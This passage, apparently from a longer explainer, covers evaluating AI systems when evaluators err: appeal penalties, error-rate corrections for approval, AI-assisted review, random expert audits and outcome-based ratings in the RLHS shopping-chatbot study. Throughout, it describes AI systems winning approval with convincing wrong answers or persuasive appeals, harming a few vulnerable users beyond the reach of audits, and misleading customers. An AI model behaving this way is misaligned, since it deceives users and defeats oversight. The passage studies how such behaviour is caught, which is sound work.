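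Ordinary training can discourage honest disagreement. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer scores 0 and the expected wrong answer scores 1. A designer could let the system appeal to an independent reviewer, with 1 point for a successful appeal and a loss of c points for a failed one. Appealing is then worthwhile only if the probability of success is above

c / (1 + c)

With c at 3, the system should appeal only if it is more than 75% sure of success. The penalty discourages it from disputing every bad mark. The reviewer should redo the calculation and not just read the appeal, or the system could learn to make its appeals convincing instead of its answers.

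An AI system that is right may also fail to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to judge solutions itself, and it became accurate. When they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to sway.

### Estimating error rates

If a designer knows how often evaluators make each kind of mistake, she can estimate true accuracy from the approval rate. Let A be the approval rate, a the share of right answers that evaluators approve and b the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

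estimated accuracy = (A − b) / (a − b)

In the worked example, this gives (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70, the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI judges, measuring a and b on answers that people have also checked. In one of its examples, estimating accuracy to within about 5 points takes about 200 checked answers. The same formula works for human evaluators if experts check a sample of their judgements.

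The error rates must be measured on outputs from the model under test, because training can change them. In the milder version of the worked example, training raised b from 20% to 80% and approval to 87%. With the old rates, the formula would give an accuracy of 96%, but the actual accuracy is still 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns about applying one set of measured error rates to different models.

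With the new rates, the formula gives the right answer again:

(0.87 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.70

But the estimate is now much less precise. A one-point error in the approval rate changes it by 10 points, compared with 1.4 before training. When evaluators approve right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, their approval contains little information about accuracy, and designers need better evaluations.

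### Helping evaluators

Giving evaluators more time and a complete record of what the system did directly addresses two of the causes. AI assistance can help too, but people may copy the assistant's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that evaluators who saw an AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided evaluators when the verdict was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but brought no clear gain on questions it had got wrong.

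Assistance can still improve decisions overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes reviewers of court cases who accepted some of an assistant's mistakes but caught most of them. The assistant's correct recommendations improved decisions more than its wrong ones harmed them.

An assistant can raise evaluators' average accuracy while making them worse at catching its own mistakes. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, and that it raises their accuracy by 15 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by 11.5 points. The 20-point loss matters most if the assistant and the system under review tend to make the same mistakes. As a precaution, evaluators can record their own judgement before they see the assistant's.

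### Auditing a sample

Experts can't check every answer, but they can check a random sample much more thoroughly than ordinary evaluators do. They can also make convincing mistakes unprofitable. Suppose experts audit 5% of answers, recognize every wrong one and deduct a penalty. In the worked example, the convincing wrong answer has an advantage of 0.26 in approval (0.95 against 0.69). Honest answers are also wrong 30% of the time and sometimes incur the penalty, so it has to exceed

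0.26 / (0.05 × 0.7) = 7.4

for honest answers to score better. If the auditors missed half of the convincing mistakes but no plain ones, the penalty would have to be 26.

Random samples are worse at finding behaviour aimed at a few people. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and one or two bad conversations may look like isolated mistakes. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from users who seem vulnerable or dependent on the system. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations from training, since general tests may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

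### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers are easier to judge after the person has acted on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one version of a shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed. Language models served as the evaluators in training.

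The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met a given requirement, and buyers could then return the product. For value, a purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, with lower prices scoring higher.

| Training | Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | Value to the customer | Regretted decisions |
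|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. On average, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Simulated outcomes let developers train a chatbot without waiting for real customers to suffer from bad advice. The simulation can be inaccurate, but as long as it doesn't rely on the chatbot's own claims, the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating.

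Real outcomes can take years to appear and may have many causes, and some never become known. In the test with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.
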